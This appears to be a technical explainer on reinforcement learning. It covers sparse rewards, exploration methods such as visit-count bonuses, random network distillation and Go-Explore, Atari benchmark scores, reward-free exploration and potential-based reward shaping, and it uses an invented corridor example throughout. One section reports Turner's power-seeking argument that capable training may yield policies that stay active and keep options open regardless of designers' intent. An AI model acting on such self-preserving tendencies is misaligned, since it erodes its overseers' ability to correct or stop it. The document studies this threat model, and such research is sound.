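# Reward shaping and how far learned policies reach into rarely visited states

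## Rewards, policies and the states a learner seldom visits

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts in a setting such as a board game or a warehouse, a rule scores what happens, and training makes actions followed by high scores more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs that beat world champions at Go and programs that play dozens of Atari video games.

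This kind of training responds only to rewards the program actually receives. If an outcome requires a long and exact series of actions, a program that has just started learning may never reach it, and the reward for that outcome then has no effect on what it learns. Designers often address this by rewarding progress along the way, which is called reward shaping. In 2021 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher then at Oregon State University, made a claim about how much reward shaping a training process needs and what behaviour to expect once it needs little.

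### The basic vocabulary

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. The agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent is in a state, which is the situation it has to act on, such as the position on a chessboard or the charge left in a battery. The agent picks an action, then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The description of a state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

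A reward function assigns numerical rewards to states, actions or outcomes. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot that collects empty soda cans receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. A policy is the rule, fixed or learned, that an agent uses to pick an action in each state. Formally, it gives a probability for every available action in every state, so it covers even states the agent has never visited.

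Many tasks fall into episodes, which are separate runs such as one game or one trip through a maze. An episode ends in a terminal state, and the next one starts afresh. The return is the total reward from a given moment onwards. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, the discount rate, so that the return becomes

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the 21st action is multiplied by 0.9²⁰, which reduces it to about 12% of its original size. With γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

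A sparse reward is zero except at a few states or at the end of an episode. In chess, for example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every position in between. An exercise in Sutton and Barto describes a robot that receives 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and shows no improvement after a good deal of training. Two faults could explain this. The robot may escape every time but take longer than necessary, since without discounting a late escape earns the same return as a quick one. A reward of −1 for every time step would fix that. Or the robot may never have found the exit, in which case it has received only zeros and has had nothing to learn from.

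Exploration is the usual answer to the second fault. It means trying actions or seeking out states in order to learn about them, at the expense of collecting rewards that the agent already knows how to get. A common and crude form is to take a random action every so often. Reward shaping is the other answer: the designers add rewards to those for the task itself in order to guide learning, for instance a small payment for each step that brings the robot nearer to the exit. (One variety, potential-based shaping, pays out the discounted change in a score given to each state, and leaves the set of optimal policies as it was.)

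### A corridor with four outcomes

In an invented example, an agent moves through a corridor with 20 forks in a row. Each fork has one correct turn and one wrong turn. The correct side varies between forks, so an agent that always turns the same way will not get through. A wrong turn ends the episode at a near outcome, N. After 20 correct turns, the agent reaches a room where it picks one of three outcomes, F1, F2 or F3, and the episode ends. A reward function gives 1 to one of the four outcomes and 0 to the rest. Rewards are not discounted.

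The corridor therefore has four reward functions, which differ only in which outcome gives a reward of 1. If it is N, any policy that is sure to take a wrong turn somewhere is optimal. If it is F2, an optimal policy has to take all 20 right turns and then pick F2. The best possible return is exactly 1 in every case. Rewards are not discounted, because with γ = 0.9 a far outcome would be worth only an eighth as much as N at the first fork, and a policy might neglect the far outcomes because of their lower value. Without discounting, they are worth as much as N, and the only difficulty is finding them. An agent still cannot delay indefinitely, because no episode lasts longer than 21 actions.

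An agent that turns at random rarely finds them. Half of its episodes end at the first fork and a quarter at the second. On average, it faces about two forks before it lands at N. It reaches the room with probability 2⁻²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes. If it also picks at random in the room, it ends at F2 about once in three million episodes.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), a collection of small diagnostic tests from DeepMind, includes a close relative of the corridor called Deep Sea. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns and sinks one row per step, moving left or right as it goes. It earns a reward of 1 if it moves right at every step. Random moves achieve this with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode, the same halving at each step as in the corridor. Unlike the corridor, Deep Sea also draws the agent in the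 wrong direction, because each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N and each move left carries none. After a wrong move in Deep Sea, the agent can no longer earn the reward but keeps sinking to the bottom, whereas a wrong turn in the corridor ends the episode at once. Researchers still use the test, and *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), a paper on learning when the environment changes, includes a ten-row version.

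### Where an agent can go, where it has been and where it ends up

People can easily confuse the states an agent could reach, the states it visited in training, and the states its finished policy visits.

A state is reachable in principle if some sequence of actions leads to it with nonzero probability. This depends only on the environment. In Deep Sea, the agent moves at most one column to the right per row, so it cannot reach the cells above the diagonal, which make up 45 of the 100 cells in the ten-row version. In the corridor, every fork and every outcome is reachable.

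Training reach is the set of states that a learning process visits with appreciable probability during training. It depends on the policy the agent follows while learning, how long training lasts and any shaping the designers supply. Osband and colleagues give each agent 10,000 episodes of Deep Sea. An agent that turns at random in the corridor for the same number of episodes gets past the tenth fork in about ten of them, and has about a 1% chance of reaching the room even once. Nothing blocks the way to the room, but this learner's training reach ends somewhere past the tenth fork.

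A finished policy usually visits only a small part of the states that training covered. The can-collecting robot may have run its battery flat many times while learning, and for that reason it may afterwards recharge in time and never run flat again. A finished policy can also encounter situations after release that never came up in training. It still specifies an action for them, since a policy covers every state.

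The behaviour of a finished policy therefore doesn't show how far the learner got in training. Suppose the reward of 1 is on N, and two learners both learn to turn wrong at the first fork. One may have walked the whole corridor many times, found nothing of value in the room and settled on N, while the other may never have got past the tenth fork. They behave the same way after training, and only a change in the reward function would reveal the difference.

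A state can be rarely visited for more than one reason. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) consider the highest probability of visiting each state under any policy. In their toy example, this probability is zero for one state, which no policy can reach, and one in a million for another, because the environment's transitions almost never lead there. They call a state insignificant if this probability falls below a chosen threshold. They ignore such states because, with rewards between 0 and 1, a state that no policy can visit more than once in a million episodes hardly changes any policy's expected return.

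The far outcomes in the corridor are rare in a different sense, because they are rare only for an agent that does not know the way. F2 scores 1 on Jin and colleagues' measure, the highest possible value, since a policy that knows the way gets there every time. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) defines a state and action at a given time step as significant with respect to a particular policy if that policy visits them with more than a set probability. Random turning reaches the room too seldom to meet any threshold of one in a million or more, but a policy that has learned the 20 turns reaches it as reliably as it reaches the first fork. Rarity relative to a policy is the kind that matters for reward shaping, because shaping changes the policy and cannot change what the environment permits.

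In some tasks, persistence and luck both matter. In RiverSwim, an older test that *Space-sampled Value Decay* also includes, an agent can collect a reward of 5 at the starting end of a row of six states or swim against a current towards a reward of 10,000 at the far end. Each stroke against the current has a 0.35 probability of moving the agent forward (0.40 from the starting end). Otherwise, the agent stays put or drifts back.

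A state that training never visits differs from one that it visits rarely. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game notorious for its sparse rewards. If an agent cannot work out how to leave the first room, no reward outside that room can affect the policy it learns, whether the reward is 1 or a billion. A single visit puts the reward into the training data, though its effect on the learner is uncertain. The distinction is clear in theory but less so in practice, because training is finite. If a learner turns at random for 10,000 episodes, the room in the corridor is nominally "rarely visited", but in 99 training runs out of 100 the learner never sees it.

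### Pac-Man and behaviour that serves many goals

Here, "instrumental behaviour" means behaviour that helps achieve a great many different goals, such as staying active or keeping options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with Pac-Man, the video game in which a player moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. They keep the rules of movement and death but set aside the usual score, so any final state of the game might have the highest reward. In their example, turning left takes Pac-Man into a ghost and ends the game at once, while reaching any of the thousands of other final states requires him to stay alive for now. So for most reward functions the best policy avoids the ghost, even though those functions need not reward survival itself.

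Turner and Tadepalli reduce the example to three final outcomes: death by the ghost, a cherry and an apple. Suppose these are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which allows six assignments. Death is worth 10 in two of them and a fruit is worth 10 in the other four, so survival is optimal in four of the six. This is a count of possible reward functions, not a prediction of which ones people will write. Turner and colleagues note that designers may well be more likely to specify some than others.

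The corridor has the same shape. Three of its four outcomes lie beyond the last fork, so taking the right turns is instrumental behaviour for three of the four reward functions. But the argument so far concerns optimal policies, which go to the best outcome wherever it is, and a learner has to find that outcome first. Turner and Tadepalli remark that turning a steering wheel at random is not the same as driving to a randomly chosen destination. An agent that picks one of the corridor's outcomes at random and then goes there passes through the room three times out of four, while one that picks each turn at random gets to the room less than once in a million episodes. An untrained learner is usually much closer to the second agent.

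### Turner's claim

In 2021, Turner extended the reasoning about Pac-Man from ideal agents to trained ones. He claimed that the less reward shaping a training process needs to reach hard-to-reach outcomes, the more reward functions there are for which designers can redirect its trained policies towards those outcomes by swapping which outcomes get which rewards and training again. Turner calls a process retargetable if such a swap moves its typical result from one set of outcomes to another, and he gave a formal criterion for when this is enough to produce instrumental behaviour. He and Tadepalli later stressed that retargetability is a property of the training process, while a tendency to stay alive or keep options open is a property of the resulting policy.

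Two training processes in the corridor illustrate his point. One reaches the room only if the designers add a small reward for every right turn, while the other reaches it without help. When the reward of 1 is on N, both produce policies that end at N. If the designers then move that reward to F2 and change nothing else, the process that needs no help produces a policy that walks the corridor and picks F2. The other still produces policies that end at N, and to redirect it the designers would have to add 20 other rewards as well as move the original one.

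In Pac-Man, most outcomes can be reached only through instrumental behaviour. Turner inferred that if this is true more generally, and if more capable training needs less help to reach those outcomes, then more capable training should produce more policies that stay active and keep their options open, whatever the designers wanted. He and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that the learning agents of the day posed no such danger, because they could not learn such complex action sequences. They expected more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable, but labelled this speculation.

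The claim raises two empirical questions about trained systems. The first is whether needing less shaping widens the set of reward functions for which redirection works. The second is whether the resulting policies behave as one would expect from counting outcomes.

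## Why sparse rewards teach little without exploration

A short proof quantifies how little a learner can gain from rewards that it never receives or is unlikely to receive.

Take two reward functions, R and R′, that agree everywhere except on a set of states X. Train the same learner on each of them, and use the same random numbers in both runs, so that both start from the same policy and every chance event falls the same way. Until one of the runs enters X, both have received identical rewards and have therefore made identical updates. They pick the same next action and arrive in the same next state. It follows that both runs enter X at the same moment or neither ever does, and if neither does, they end with the same policy. Only runs that visit X can end differently. If p is the probability that training visits X at least once, then for any set of policies B

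|P(B under R) − P(B under R′)| ≤ p,

where P(B under R) is the probability that training on R ends with a policy in B. The size of the rewards plays no part in this. The proof does assume that the reward function affects the learner only through the rewards it collects, so it does not apply to a planning program that can read the reward function directly, or to a person with a treasure map.

An agent that turns at random in the corridor has about a 0.95% chance of seeing the room at least once in 10,000 episodes (1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^10,000). Let X consist of F1, F2 and F3, and suppose the learner keeps turning at random until it receives a reward. About 99% of training runs then end with the same policy however the designers distribute rewards among the three far outcomes. The learner would need about 727,000 episodes for an even chance of seeing the room at least once, and each additional fork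 would double that number.

If the designers move the reward of 1 from F1 to N, however, X contains N. Almost every episode ends in N, so p is practically 1. The bound then allows the two runs to end with quite different policies, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

Training can also make a rarely visited state even less likely to be reached. In Deep Sea, a grid where each move right carries a small penalty, a learner that hasn't yet found the reward has seen only the penalty for moving right, so it learns to avoid that move. If its probability of moving right falls from 1/2 to 1/10, its chance of crossing a ten-row grid falls from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 10 billion. The chance of reaching the reward therefore depends on the whole course of training, and it can be far lower than under random behaviour.

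An outcome may be rare even when it is a single step away. Turner described an agent with three actions, one leading to candy, one to chocolate and one to a hug. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run return for each action in each state. In a hundred steps with some random choices, it will very probably try all three actions and learn to take whichever one the designers reward. Turner then raised the number of actions to a trillion, with two leading to the chocolate and the rest divided equally between the candy and the hug. The chance that a million random actions include one of those two is about 1 in 500,000, so a reward on the chocolate almost never affects the result. Q-learning would still find the chocolate with unlimited time. But Yuan (2022) points out in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning is guaranteed to reach an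 optimal policy only if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Real training stops long before that.

### Why gradients fade with distance

Policy gradient methods represent a policy as a list of adjustable numbers and repeatedly shift those numbers in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. The gradient points in this direction, and its length measures how much a small shift would raise the expected return.

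Suppose the reward of 1 is on F2. If a policy turns correctly at the first fork with probability p₁, at the second with probability p₂ and so on, and picks F2 in the room with probability q, then its expected return is p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀ × q. A small increase in p₁ raises the expected return in proportion to the product of the other factors, so it has almost no effect unless the policy is already likely to make all the other choices correctly. That product is 2⁻¹⁹ × 1/3, or about 0.0000006, for a random policy, and 1 for a policy that already takes the other 19 turns correctly and always picks F2.

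This is the exact gradient, which averages over every possible episode. A learner has to estimate it from the episodes it has had, and if none of them ended at F2, the estimate is zero.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that even the exact gradient can be useless. Its example is a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each, where the only reward is 1 for a particular action in the last state. To earn it, the agent has to take the same action in every state along the chain, and the starting policy takes that action with a probability below 1/4 in each. This start isn't unusually bad, because in any state at least one of four actions has a probability of 1/4 or less. For any starting policy, someone could therefore build a chain where the reward depends on actions the policy rarely takes. *MADE* (2021) later used the same chain to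 compare plain policy gradients with versions that push the learner away from regions it has already explored.

With a discount rate of H/(H + 1), the length of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) once the chain is long enough. For H = 600, this is less than 10⁻⁷¹, while the policy's expected return is at least 75 below the best possible. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. In longer chains, many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the return's curvature to escape flat regions don't help either. A procedure that stops when the gradient is tiny would stop at this policy as it would at an optimal one.

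The result concerns one family of methods. Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms that explore deliberately can solve the same chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. They also analyse the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the action probabilities in each state according to the value of each action, however rarely the policy visits that state. With exact values, it comes within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, which for this chain is 2(H + 1)²/ε. But computing exact values requires knowing what lies at the end of the chain, and a learner that estimated them from random episodes would still get zeros.

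The difficulty of exploration depends heavily on where episodes begin. Agarwal and colleagues measure it by comparing how often an optimal policy is in each state with how often training episodes start there. In the chain, this ratio is infinite because every episode starts at the same end. If training starts cover all the states an optimal policy visits, the ratio is finite and their upper bound on the number of updates applies. For example, if each episode in the corridor started at a random fork, a random policy would reach the room about once in 20 episodes, mostly from the last few forks. The agent could then learn the last turn first and work back from there.

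In OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, each training episode starts from a state in a demonstration of the game. OpenAI concluded that in games like this one, finding a rewarding sequence of actions is harder than learning to repeat it. The method works only if someone can already play the game and the training software can restore the game to an earlier state.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

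Without a demonstration, a learner needs some other incentive to explore. A visit-count bonus adds a small reward for reaching rarely visited states. A common form is β/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state so far and β scales the bonus.

Suppose a learner with this bonus begins with 1,000 random episodes in the corridor. It visits the second fork about 500 times and the eleventh about once. The bonus is now about β/22 at the second fork and β at the eleventh, so training reinforces the ten correct turns that led to the eleventh. As the learner returns to that fork, the bonus there shrinks, and the less visited twelfth fork offers a larger one. The learner gets further along the corridor in this way until it reaches the room, even though the task reward has been zero throughout. In terms of the bound, p rises towards 1, and a reward on F2 can then have an effect.

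A visit-count bonus is an added reward that guides learning, so it technically counts as reward shaping as well as exploration. But designers can use it without knowing which turns are correct, as they would need to if they rewarded each correct turn. It works equally well whether the reward is on F1, F2 or F3. It therefore seems fair to say that a learner with a general-purpose bonus needs little reward shaping in Turner's sense.

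Counting works when the same states recur. In a video game, two screens are rarely identical, so almost every state would have a count of one. Random network distillation (RND) avoids this problem by using two neural networks instead of counts. The first has random weights that never change, and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. Its predictions become accurate for familiar kinds of screen and remain poor for unfamiliar ones, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. Other methods use the error in predicting the next screen.

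Bonuses of this kind have two well-known weaknesses, both of which Yuan discusses. The first is the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for failed predictions gets stuck in front of a source of pure noise, such as a television that changes channels at random, because it never learns to predict the next picture. The second is that bonuses shrink as states become familiar, so the agent may lose its incentive to explore before it has found anything. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, add that the bonus keeps changing while the agent is learning to collect it, and they consider it wasteful to retrain a policy repeatedly to keep up.

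*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) makes some progress on noise with a bonus that depends on learning progress, which pure noise does not offer. An agent with this bonus achieved a non-trivial score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

### Going back before exploring

Even with a bonus, a learner has to find its way back to the frontier in every episode, using a policy that may have changed since it last got there. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) announced a method that handles the return separately from exploration. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has encountered and groups similar ones into cells. It repeatedly chooses a cell from the archive, returns to it by restoring a saved copy of the game, explores from there, and adds any new cells to the archive.

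Suppose a corridor has 20 two-way forks, a wrong turn ends the episode, and the only reward is in a room at the end. A learner that turns at random and starts from the first fork each time needs about a million episodes on average to reach the room, because each fork doubles the expected number. If the learner can instead return to the furthest fork it has reached and turn at random from there, it makes an average of one wrong turn per fork. Each fork then adds about one episode instead of doubling the total, so the learner needs about 21 episodes to reach the room.

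The search produces a sequence of actions that worked once, but replaying it will eventually fail if the game contains any randomness. Go-Explore's second phase therefore uses the sequence as a demonstration to train a policy. Training starts near the end of the demonstration, and once the agent can finish from there, the starting point moves back a little, until the agent can play from the beginning. Like the earlier remedy, this method chooses where episodes start, but the program produces its own demonstration.

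Mhammedi and Cohan's method, Go-With-Uncertainty, keeps the two phases but replaces the archive with a population of game copies, for example 32 in a group. Each copy plays a short burst of 3 to 20 steps. Its moves are close to random: it repeats one action, switching to another with probability 0.2 at each step. If the character dies in a copy, that copy restarts from the surviving copy with the highest score. Ties go to the copy whose current screen gives the largest RND error. If the character has died in every copy, they all go back between 1 and 20 bursts and try again. When Mhammedi and Cohan stopped using the RND error to choose among copies, exploration failed, so most of the reach came from choosing good copies to continue from.

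### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and ropes, dodges skulls and collects keys that open doors. Lintunen and Machado (2026) estimate in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that the first key takes about 70 correct decisions. To finish the first level, a player must visit at least 15 of its 24 rooms, collect three of the four keys and save two of them until near the end. When Stanley and Clune announced Go-Explore, the best earlier algorithm averaged 11,347 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and no algorithm had scored above zero on Pitfall, another Atari game with very sparse rewards.

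The table gives average scores on both games. The figures for the human player and the first four programs come from Lintunen and Machado, and those for the other five from Mhammedi and Cohan.

| Player or method | Main way of exploring | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| DQN | Random actions | 0 | −338 |
| Rainbow | Random noise in the network | 40 | 0 |
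| DreamerV3 | Practice in a learned model of the game | 1,829 | 0 |
| Wayfarer | Skills discovered by the agent | 4,187 | −3 |
| RND | Prediction-error bonus | 8,152 | −3 |
| MEME | Novelty bonuses | 9,429 | 7,821 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | Prediction-error bonus | about 14,500 | about 16,200 |
| Go-Explore | Archive and return | 43,791 | 6,945 |
| Go-With-Uncertainty | Population search and return | 196,312 | 101,972 |

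These numbers are not a fair comparison because the programs had different amounts of play and different privileges. Go-Explore searched in a version of the game without randomness. Go-With-Uncertainty could restore saved games during its search, which ran with Pitfall's timer switched off. The Go-Explore figure is for the variant without built-in knowledge of the game. With such knowledge, it did far better, and NVIDIA's *Retracing AI's Steps Go-Explore Algorithms Solve Trickiest Atari Games* reports that it beat the human world record on Montezuma's Revenge.

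Programs that explore by random actions or noise scored almost nothing on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames of play. Exploration bonuses raised scores to around 10,000, and searches that return to earlier states scored many times higher. OpenAI's judgement that exploration is the harder half of the game seems outdated for programs that can restore saved states, because Mhammedi and Cohan found that turning the discovered sequences into a policy took far more resources than discovering them. Their search also found a previously unknown bug in the game, which they had to exclude by treating it as a failure.

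Saved states are easy to restore in a simulator but usually impossible to restore in the physical world, so it also matters how well an agent does without them. Lintunen and Machado's program, Wayfarer, learns from a single unbroken stream of play. It looks for features of the screen that change slowly as the agent moves, such as which part of the map it is in, and trains ten skills that push these features up or down. Each skill runs for several steps before the agent chooses again, so a long route takes fewer decisions. If an agent in the corridor had ten skills, and at each stage one of them would carry it through five forks, random choices would reach the room once in 10,000 attempts. In the detective game Private Eye, a single skill led all the way to a gun that takes about 600 correct individual moves to reach. Wayfarer had learned this skill after 6% of training.

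Slow features can mislead an agent much as noise does. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the slowest-changing feature at first tracked the two slowest cars, which the agent cannot influence. Lintunen and Machado corrected this by also training the network to predict which action the agent had taken. The feature then tracked the agent's position.

On the ten hard Atari games in their test, Wayfarer did better overall than earlier agents that learn from a single stream, and it came close to the human reference on Montezuma's Revenge. But visiting more states helps little with the task if those states contain no reward. In Pitfall, Wayfarer learned early in training to cross a deadly puddle, climb out of holes and travel underground, yet it never achieved a positive score.

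Hints from designers also still help. *TopoExplore* (2026), which adds topological signals to Go-Explore, attributes its improvement on Montezuma's Revenge to cues about doors and keys and could not show that the topological signals helped. In three tasks with a simulated robotic hand, Mhammedi and Cohan gave their search an extra reward of 1 when the hand first touched the door handle, the hammer or the ball. They dropped this reward when training the final policies, which succeeded in at least 95% of attempts on average. Prior knowledge can also come from a language model, but in *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o identified the key as the goal in Montezuma's Revenge and then could not carry out the moves to get it.

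### Exploring once for every reward function

All these methods explore for a single task. If the designers change the reward function, they may have to start again. Jin and colleagues asked whether a learner could instead explore an environment once, without rewards, and then find a good policy for any reward function it is given later.

Jin and colleagues' procedure has an exploration phase and a planning phase. The environment has S states and A actions, an episode lasts H steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. In the exploration phase, the learner takes each combination of a state and a time step in turn and trains on an invented reward that is 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. Random actions would not be enough with such sparse rewards, so the learner uses EULER, an existing algorithm that explores deliberately and has a proven guarantee. This produces a large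 collection of policies that together can reach every reasonably accessible state. The learner then plays many more episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from this collection, and records what happens.

In the planning phase, the learner no longer interacts with the environment. It uses its records to estimate how often each action in each state leads to each next state. Given a reward function, it then computes the best policy for the estimated environment with a standard planning method. If the reward function changes, it repeats only the planning step.

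Jin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the resulting policies are within ε of the best possible return for every reward function at once. The number of episodes this takes is at most

c × (H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε),

where c is a constant and ι is a logarithm that grows slowly with S, A, H, the accuracy and the required confidence. Someone may even choose the reward functions after seeing how the learner did on earlier ones, and the guarantee still holds.

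The corridor has 25 states, up to three actions and episodes of at most 21 steps. With ε = 0.1, the formula's first term comes to more than 700 billion episodes even without the constant and the logarithm, while random turning finds the room about once in a million episodes. But the formula grows much more slowly as the corridor gets longer. With 40 forks instead of 20, the first term would grow about 90-fold and the second about 1,100-fold, leaving logarithms aside, while the average wait for a random learner would grow a million-fold. The formula is also a worst-case guarantee, and a sensible explorer would need far fewer episodes in a corridor where each turn always has the same result.

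Preparing for every reward function takes more episodes than preparing for one. If the reward function is known in advance, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to SAH²/ε². Jin and colleagues proved that without this knowledge, any method with their guarantee needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case, which is S times as many. A learner with one known goal can ignore many details of where its actions lead, but one that must prepare for any pattern of rewards needs the probability of arriving in each possible next state. Jin and colleagues left open whether fewer episodes would be enough for a short list of reward functions that is fixed in advance but hidden during exploration.

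The guarantee exempts the insignificant states, because no amount of skill would yield enough visits to learn what happens there. Jin and colleagues draw the line at a probability of δ = ε/(2SH²). There are at most S × H combinations of a state and a time step, every policy reaches each neglected combination with probability below δ, and the rewards from that point on add up to at most H. Even if the learner is completely wrong about all of them, they change the expected return of any policy by at most

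S × H × δ × H = ε/2,

which fits within the permitted error. For the states above the line, the data contain every action at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as the best policy for getting there and taking that action would produce it.

The far outcomes of the corridor lie well above the line, so after the exploration phase, a learner can produce a policy for F1, F2, F3 or N on request, without added rewards for any of the turns. The exemption for states below the line depends on rewards staying between 0 and 1. A reward of a billion in a state that the best policy reaches once in a million episodes would add 1,000 to the expected return. Dividing all rewards by a billion would bring them back into range, but the permitted error would have to shrink by the same factor, so the state would no longer fall below the line.

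A simpler scheme in the same paper shows how close this is to a visit-count bonus. It adapts R-MAX, an older exploration algorithm, by giving a reward of 1 in any state where the learner has not yet tried every action often enough and 0 in all others. The learner also covers the environment eventually, but the bound on the number of episodes it needs is much worse.

The original result applies only to environments small enough to list state by state, which excludes those an agent sees through a camera or a game screen. Later work replaces the list with formulas that carry over from one state to similar ones. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) covers problems in which the relevant quantities are weighted sums of known features, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) extends the approach to more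 flexible formulas. In some environments, an agent needs extra data when it doesn't know the reward function, but *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that this requirement disappears for linear Markov decision processes, where both the transitions and the rewards have this weighted-sum form.

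## How much reward shaping a distant state needs

Paying a learner for progress can teach it to collect the payments and neglect the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of payment that avoids this. They give every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and a move from s to s′ then pays

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward, where γ is the discount rate. This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with these payments exactly when it is optimal without them.

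### Why the payments cancel out

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Discounted to the start of the episode, the added payments come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent's actions can't affect. The shaping rewards therefore change the expected return of every policy by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. In a task that never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. As Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the argument covers every policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain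 nearly optimal.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that nonzero potentials in final states can make an agent prefer a worse outcome. In its example, an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, so moving there gives a shaped reward of 1,000γ. The other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, which gives 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, the agent prefers the state with no task reward. Cancelling only the last shaping reward doesn't solve the problem, because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier. The final potential itself has to be 0. This also applies when an episode ends at a time limit. The state the agent is in at that point needs a potential of 0 for that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

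Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from one that multiplies all rewards by a positive number, can make a poor policy optimal in some environment. Designers who know nothing about the environment therefore have no other safe option. In a particular environment, other bonuses may be harmless. In the 20-fork corridor with a task reward of 1 on F2, for instance, the designers could add 0.05 for each correct turn and never subtract it later. A walk to F2 would then earn 2, a walk to F1 or F3 would earn 1, and a walk with a wrong turn would earn at most 0.95, so the best policy would not change.

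*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that every non-trivial environment has bonuses that are harmless, meaning they don't change which actions are best for the task, but are not potential-based. Its method adjusts an exploration bonus only where the bonus would otherwise change which actions are best. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method did better than the unadjusted bonus, which none of the earlier methods for making such bonuses harmless did.

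### A temporary pull through the corridor

Suppose the potential is k/20 after k right turns in the corridor, and 0 at all four outcomes. Without discounting, each right turn adds a shaping reward of 0.05. A wrong turn after k right turns subtracts k/20, which is all the shaping reward the agent has collected so far. An agent that reaches the room has collected 1 and loses it on picking an outcome, so the shaping rewards sum to zero in every complete episode. If the potential were instead 1 at the far outcomes, the agent would keep its shaping reward there. With the task reward on N, walking to F1 would then yield as much reward as N.

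The next agent uses Q-learning, and its estimates all start at 0. It picks the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. If the task reward is on F2 and there is no shaping, its estimates stay at 0 until it first picks F2, so it turns at random and reaches the room about once in a million episodes. With shaping, the first correct turn at any fork raises the estimate for that turn above 0, and the agent repeats it. A wrong turn at any fork after the first lowers the estimate for that turn, and the agent avoids it from then on. On average, the agent makes one wrong turn at the first fork and half a wrong turn at each of the others, so it reaches the room after ten or eleven failed episodes.

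The pull fades as the estimates become accurate. After k right turns, the estimate for another right turn settles at 1 − k/20 and the estimate for a wrong turn at −k/20. The gap is 1, the same as without shaping. Yet after 10,000 episodes, the shaped learner has long since learned the way to F2, while the unshaped one has almost certainly never reached the room. Theorems about optimal policies, including those behind the Pac-Man example, apply equally to both cases, so they cannot predict this difference.

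How much shaping helps also depends on how the learner updates. Policy gradient methods follow the gradient of the expected return. Potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return, so it leaves that gradient unchanged. In Agarwal and colleagues' chain, the exact gradient is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, and it would be just as small with shaping. Q-learning benefits because it updates after each step, using its own still-inaccurate estimates of later rewards. A shaping reward can therefore influence its choices well before it learns that later shaping rewards will cancel that one out.

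### Shaping as a set of initial estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learning agent gets the same guidance if the designers add no rewards and simply raise its initial estimates. Suppose one learner starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping payments. Another starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward r. After a step from s to s′, each learner changes its estimate in proportion to an error. As long as both have made the same changes so far, the error is the same for both:

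r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

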